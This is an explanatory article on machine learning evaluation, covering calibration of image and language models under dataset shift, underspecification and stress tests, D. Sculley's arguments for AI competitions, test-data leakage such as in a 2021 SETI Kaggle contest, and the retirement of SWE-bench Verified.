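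Plex roughly halved the average ECE on ordinary image test sets, where it was already low, and cut it by about 3 percentage points on shifted ones. Enlarging a single network until it needed four times the computing usually helped more than running four of the smaller networks together. Tran and colleagues also found that networks that better fit their general training data were more reliable overall, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.76 for the uncertainty tasks, so a better fit does not guarantee better calibration.

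### Newer image models

Calibration improved in some image models that appeared after 2019. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 models from 16 families and confirmed that calibration gets worse under shift. But in some recent families, such as Vision Transformers, it worsened so slowly that the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice.

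Minderer and colleagues found that models that were well calibrated on ordinary images also tended to be well calibrated on shifted ones. In the 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, better calibration on ordinary data usually did not carry over. The results may differ because Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of correcting the same network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different networks.

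The 2021 study also found a weakness in ECE. When a group contains few predictions, chance can create a gap between confidence and accuracy, which inflates ECE most for less accurate models. In one family of networks, the more accurate members looked better or worse calibrated depending on how many groups the researchers used. Small differences in ECE are therefore weak evidence of a real difference in calibration, especially when the figures come from different studies.

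Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the opposite fault, too little confidence, in three newer image models. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. On a newly collected set of similar photographs, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

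The improvement came partly from two errors cancelling. A shift in the data tends to raise a model's confidence relative to its accuracy, which offsets any underconfidence it had before the shift. Temperature scaling removes that initial underconfidence. When Hekler and colleagues applied it to a model called EVA, the ECE under the strongest corruption was 0.034 higher than with no correction. The advantage also depended on what the images showed. After the researchers adapted models to pictures of skin lesions, calibration again got worse as errors increased.

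In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner, tissue stain or camera location, rather than the artificial corruptions used in 2019. Ensembles of three models still improved calibration under shift, and they did best when the members started from large pretrained models. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked better on shifted data than applying it to the average.

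For single models, Roschewitz and colleagues also tried adding unrelated pictures of textures to the recalibration data, about one for every ten ordinary pictures. This improved calibration under shift but sometimes worsened it on ordinary data, and it often harmed ensembles.

*Plex* had already shown that improving large models with ensembles takes a lot of computation. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) adds that networks adapted from the same pretrained model are often too similar for averaging to help much. Roschewitz and colleagues used several pretrained models, which may have kept their ensembles varied enough to avoid this problem.

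### Language models

The 2019 design is hard to repeat with large language models. Their training data covers much of the web, and companies rarely publish that data, so outsiders cannot easily tell which questions are unfamiliar to a model. Researchers instead compare a model before and after a stage of training, or test it on tasks left out of that stage.

A base model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Post-training then adapts it to follow instructions and give useful answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are remarkably well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, although they are trained only to predict the next piece of text.

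Post-training often damages this calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six openly available models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The base versions had an average ECE of 0.06. The post-trained versions, used in the normal chat format, were about 5 percentage points more accurate but had an average ECE of 0.22. The chat format accounted for less than 0.03 of the increase. The models also assigned more confidence to an answer when the prompt presented it as the model's own rather than the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the measure of confidence.

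The kind of post-training affects whether a model's confidence can be trusted. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models on 500 examples in two ways. Supervised training gave the models the right answers to imitate, while reinforcement learning let them reason in writing and rewarded a correct final answer. The results below are for the smallest model, which had to judge whether a prompt was safe.

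| ECE | Dataset used in training | Unfamiliar dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 16.2% | 23.0% |
| After supervised training | 3.5% | 11.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 20.2% |

Supervised training gave the better calibration on both datasets, but its ECE more than tripled on the unfamiliar one. Reinforcement learning produced a more accurate model whose confidence stayed near 100%, so its slightly lower ECE came mostly from fewer mistakes. In a second experiment, with commonsense questions, Yaldiz and colleagues found a lower ECE on the unfamiliar dataset, which was easier. An unfamiliar task therefore does not always make calibration worse. On mathematics problems, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports ECE values above 0.3 before reinforcement learning of this kind, and more overconfidence after it.

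Difficulty may explain part of this pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, reports an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and the age already reached. When the guess had to be within one year, stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within twenty years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. A model whose confidence matched its accuracy on average can therefore become overconfident if users start asking harder questions.

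More recent models differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. It used a simpler Brier score, the squared error of the stated confidence in the chosen answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the single human tester's 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%, which scores 0.1875. The researchers emphasize that Gemini, the most accurate model, was not the best calibrated. But its score equals Claude's to three decimal places, so this is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration are separate.

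Engineers can also recalibrate language models after training. *BAS* (2026) reports that a correction fitted to held-out answers cut the ECE on a set of factual questions from 60–90% to a few percent. As with temperature scaling in 2019, the benefit depends on how closely the held-out questions resemble those the model receives in use. *CALIBER* (2026) describes training a model on mathematics problems to state its confidence before and after it reasons. The training also improved calibration on unfamiliar science and trivia questions, but gaps between confidence and accuracy remained.

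## Stress tests, competitions and public remarks: how a model should be tested

Machine learning researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the old ones. In the short position paper "Winner's Curse? On Pace, Progress, and Empirical Rigor" (2018), Sculley and his co-authors argued that scores were rising faster than standards of evidence. They said that rewarding wins weakened the analysis of why a method works, and they gave examples where this had slowed progress.

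The title "Winner's Curse?" comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, when many teams take the same test, the top score can be partly luck. Suppose 20 teams build click predictors that would all order 90% of ad pairs correctly in the long run, and each team tests its model on 10,000 pairs. The standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so if the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 90.6% on average. If only that team publishes, its model will look like an improvement even though it is no more accurate than the others.

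Sculley returned to the complaint in August 2022, telling Weights & Biases that the top conferences published roughly 10,000 papers a year, each claiming a gain of 0.5% or 1%. He doubted that the field had improved by 5,000 or 10,000 percent. Medical journals print replications, case studies and meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, but he said a machine learning paper without a new algorithm was hard to publish. In June 2025, *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* reported that the field's conferences still had no official way to challenge a flawed paper.

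### Equal scores, different models

Even a fair win on a held-out test may not show how a model will behave in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, first released as a preprint in 2020, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, including Sculley, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. These models may behave differently on other data. Which one the engineers get can depend on the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights.

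In a standard epidemic model, for example, each infected person at first infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days, so early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. We can estimate that rate from early case counts, but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the early counts, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

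With the red banners in the shoe sale, the training data favored the wrong pattern, so retraining would probably reproduce the mistake. When a procedure is underspecified, however, the data allow both good and bad models, and retraining may replace one with the other. D'Amour and colleagues therefore retrained models with small changes, often only a new random seed, and checked whether their stress-test scores varied more than their ordinary scores.

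A stress test checks one required behaviour on inputs chosen to differ from the training data. For a click predictor, engineers could compare accuracy across countries or test the model on deliberately altered records. They could also change only the colour of a banner and see whether the prediction changes when it should not.

The largest image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. The researchers also trained 30 copies of Big Transfer, a larger model, from one pretrained network, varying only how the last stage of training began. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

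| Test pictures | ResNet-50, 50 copies | Big Transfer, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Severely pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Severely altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Severely altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in varied settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

ImageNet has 50,000 test pictures, so chance would explain a spread of only about 0.2 points on the pixelated ones. The copies of ResNet-50, trained from different seeds, differed by more than that, and their ordinary scores did little to predict which would handle pixelation best. They varied much less on brightness and on objects in varied settings, so how much the seed matters depends on the requirement being tested.

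D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using five random seeds for each of three network types. The data came from the records of 703,782 patients. Hospitals order blood tests at particular times for practical reasons, and a model can learn that routine instead of the signs of disease. To test for this, the researchers changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

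For the hours between midnight and 6 a.m., the 15 models scored between 34.4 and 35.6 on ordinary data, on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms. On the altered data they scored between 32.3 and 34.3. The range grew from 1.2 to 2.0, but much of that range came from the choice of network type. Among seeds of the same type, the range grew from 0.21 to 0.53 for one type and from 0.42 to 0.85 for another, but shrank from 0.57 to 0.45 for the third. These scores are weak evidence that the seed matters.

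The models' individual decisions are stronger evidence. The researchers moved morning records to the afternoon, removed the extra blood tests, and compared two models that differed only in their seed. The first model withdrew its warning at 1,616 points in the patients' records and the second at 1,694. Only 700 of those points were common to both, so two models with similar totals could fail on different patients.

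On the pixelated photographs, an ensemble that averaged all 50 networks never beat the best single network. Choosing one model can therefore work better than averaging, but only if engineers know which stress test matters, because success on one test was often a poor predictor of success on another.

D'Amour and colleagues also suggest adding requirements to the training procedure, and this need not reduce accuracy on ordinary data. When they retrained a kidney model without the time of day, it scored 36.8 on ordinary data, slightly above the other models. But they could still recover the time of day from the model's internal signals with 85% accuracy, so deleting the feature had not removed the information.

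### What Sculley has said in interviews

A stress test requires someone to know what could go wrong. In the March 2021 MLOps Community talk, Sculley called stress tests "a useful way to encode expert knowledge about domain areas". For example, a doctor may know that the timing of a blood test reflects staffing as well as illness. Sculley also said this approach is limited because engineers cannot write down beforehand exactly what a model should do, which makes checking that it does so "a fundamentally hard problem". The quotations come from the hosts' notes rather than a full transcript.

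On 19 May 2022 Sculley discussed data debt, his extension of technical debt to data. TWIML AI's *Data Debt in Machine Learning with D. Sculley* (2022) relates the idea to a wider debate about data quality and ever larger models.

In the August 2022 interview, Sculley gave his clearest explanation of why deployment had become riskier. He said that a few hundred flips are enough to estimate how often a coin lands heads, but developers keep adding data because they want models to handle more situations. If ordinary software grew from a thousand behaviours to a million, its engineers would expect to write far more tests. He thought machine learning teams should do the same, and should ask experts where the correlations in their data might not hold.

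More tests also produce more conflicting results, since a new model may improve on some and get worse on others. Sculley recommended writing an analysis of every proposed change, however small, and meeting to debate it before approving the launch. He accepted that some of these decisions come down to judgement, and warned that human bias can affect that judgement.

The stakes Sculley described concern the reliability of products and the people who use them. In the August 2022 interview and his 2025 position paper, he did not discuss catastrophic risk, regulation or alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Neither his employers' positions nor his name on OpenAI's gpt-oss model card is evidence of his own views.

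### Questions the model has not seen

In the 2022 interview, Sculley suggested that a community like Kaggle's could help stress-test very large models. In their 2025 position paper, Sculley and colleagues went further and called AI competitions the "gold standard" for evaluating generative AI. They define a competition as a task that independent teams attempt in parallel, before a deadline, under an objective scoring rule.

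In their position paper, Sculley and colleagues want to replace IID tests of generative models with tests made only of tasks the model has never seen. They would exclude any question too similar to something the model has seen. Many good test problems are hard to solve but easy to check, so a model that has already seen the answer has a large advantage. Sculley and colleagues do not specify how similar is too similar.

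This makes leakage the main danger. Leakage occurs when a model has information it should not have in a test, and one form is contamination, where test data appear in the training data. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tried had learned the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in detail. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites audits that found leakage of 1% to 45% in popular question-answering tests, and warns that paraphrased or translated questions can escape detection.

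Sculley and colleagues propose that researchers treat a test as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. Under that rule, publishing a test makes it untrustworthy, but keeping it private prevents other researchers from repeating it exactly. They would give up exact reproducibility and have the field repeat the procedure with new questions.

Two mistakes in one Kaggle competition show how easily information leaks. In 2021 the Breakthrough Listen project, which searches for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), asked competitors to find artificial signals that the organizers had added to real radio recordings. The organizers had processed the files in label order and had not reset their timestamps, so competitors could use the timestamps to tell the classes apart.

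The second leak came from a difference in numerical precision. The organizers had matched the averages and standard deviations of the artificial signals to those of the background, but their code stored the artificial signals as 16-bit numbers and the background as 32-bit numbers. The lower precision caused tiny differences in these statistics, so a model could separate the classes without finding any signal.

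Secrecy would not have prevented either leak, because the clues were inside the files that competitors had to use. Sculley and colleagues argue that competitions help because thousands of people looking for any advantage find and report such faults quickly. This supports public scrutiny, which a secret test restricts.

### Collecting the answers later

The surest protection is to test models on information that does not yet exist when they are trained. CAFA 5, a 2023 competition with 1,625 teams, asked entrants to predict the functions of proteins that had been sequenced but whose functions no laboratory had yet established. The organizers scored the predictions months later, using findings published since the predictions were made.

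The Konwinski Prize applies the same principle to programming. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, announced it in December 2024, with Sculley on stage as Kaggle's chief executive. In *konwinski prize*, Konwinski (2024) promised $1 million for the first open-source AI to exceed 90% on a new version of SWE-bench, a test built from problems programmers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. The organizers freeze the submitted models for three months, then test them on problems reported during that time.

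*K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) reports that the first round closed in March 2025 with 616 teams. The winner solved 7.5% of the problems. TechCrunch's *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* compared this with a top score of 75% on SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier set of problems. Konwinski said he didn't yet know whether the gap was due to contamination or the difficulty of collecting new problems, but he expected to find out from later rounds.

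The two scores also came from different kinds of models. Konwinski told TechCrunch that the prize runs offline with limited computing, which favours small, open models, and that the large AI companies had not entered. The 7.5% therefore measures what the teams that entered could do under those limits, and the 67.5-point gap is not an estimate of contamination.

### Objections to competitions

Sculley and colleagues answer several objections. One is that new benchmarks appear almost daily and already supply enough fresh questions. They reply that publication spoils a fixed test, so a shared deadline has an advantage over a benchmark. Another objection is that only performance in real work matters. They accept that specialized users must run their own tests, but argue that without independent comparisons the field would lose shared knowledge of why models succeed or fail.

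A deadline may also exclude a good idea that arrives late. Sculley and colleagues respond that when Kaggle staff combined competitors' entries, the result was little or no better than the top entries alone. The existing entries therefore had little to add to one another, but a different method invented a month later might still have succeeded.

They also think LMArena, where members of the public compare two models' answers, is a strong step but not enough. An anonymous crowd supplies endless new questions, but experts can design harder and more specific ones. As evidence that competitions produce useful results, they cite a contest on the stability of RNA vaccines. In four weeks, competitors achieved a 25% improvement in predicting how quickly the molecules break down, and the organizers confirmed that the solutions worked on much longer molecules. The result is good, but Kaggle's own staff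 chose the example.

That points to a conflict of interest, because all the authors did this work at Kaggle, whose owner, Google, also develops AI models. They disclose the ownership in their acknowledgements but do not discuss it as an objection. The conflict matters because, as *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) explains, whoever runs a private test controls access, updates and scoring, and outsiders have to trust the results. The argument may still be right, but the conflict is a reason to want independent audits of hidden tests.

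Kaggle can keep a test secret by running submitted models on its own computers with no network connection. But companies usually offer their strongest models only through their own servers, so testing one means sending it the questions, which counts as a leak under the strict leakage rule. Sculley and colleagues want those companies to agree not to collect or train on test data. Until outsiders can verify that the companies comply, the competitions that best prevent leaks will tend to leave out the models many people most want to compare.

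Hidden questions can also become less useful as a test without anyone seeing them, because each reported score gives competitors a little information, and over many attempts they can adapt to it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organizers of ARC Prize, a contest in abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Sculley and colleagues cite research on Kaggle competitions in which rankings on the public part of a test closely matched those on the hidden part, despite thousands of entrants. But luck affects scores more when a test has only 100 tasks. If a program solves 25% of such tasks in the long run, its score on 100 of them has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points.

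ARC Prize has since moved to new tasks. It reported a winning score of 24.0% on hidden puzzles in its 2025 contest, at $0.20 a task. Its 2026 contest on Kaggle uses environments that resemble video games, and keeps some of them hidden so that competitors cannot train a program to memorize them.

New questions can also come from outside competitions. *EnigmaForge* (2026) describes tests that publish fresh questions every month and tests that use cryptographic proofs to let outsiders check private answers. It proposes a third method, in which software generates new puzzles, each with a provably unique solution, so nothing has to stay secret. But software that generates test data can leave clues in it, as happened in the SETI competition.

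Leakage is only one reason a score can mislead. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points to tests that do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, and to leaderboards that reduce varied behaviour to one number. Kaggle competitions usually reduce it to one number too, though Sculley argued in 2022 that they are valuable less for the winner than for the record of what thousands of teams tried, including what failed. But a single final score can still miss the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between equally accurate models. New questions do not solve that problem unless some of them are stress tests.

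### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

The later history of SWE-bench Verified supports part of the argument. OpenAI released the test in August 2024, and AI companies widely used it to report progress in programming. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described it as increasingly contaminated and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

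The rule that Sculley and colleagues proposed would count SWE-bench Verified as leaked from the day of its release. Yet OpenAI says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress at first. The rule is a sensible precaution for test designers, but it is too strict for judging when a published test stops being useful.

Besides contamination, OpenAI found that many of the automatic checks it audited rejected correct solutions, according to "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A competition with new problems would have reduced the contamination, but its organizers would still have had to write checks that accept every correct solution.
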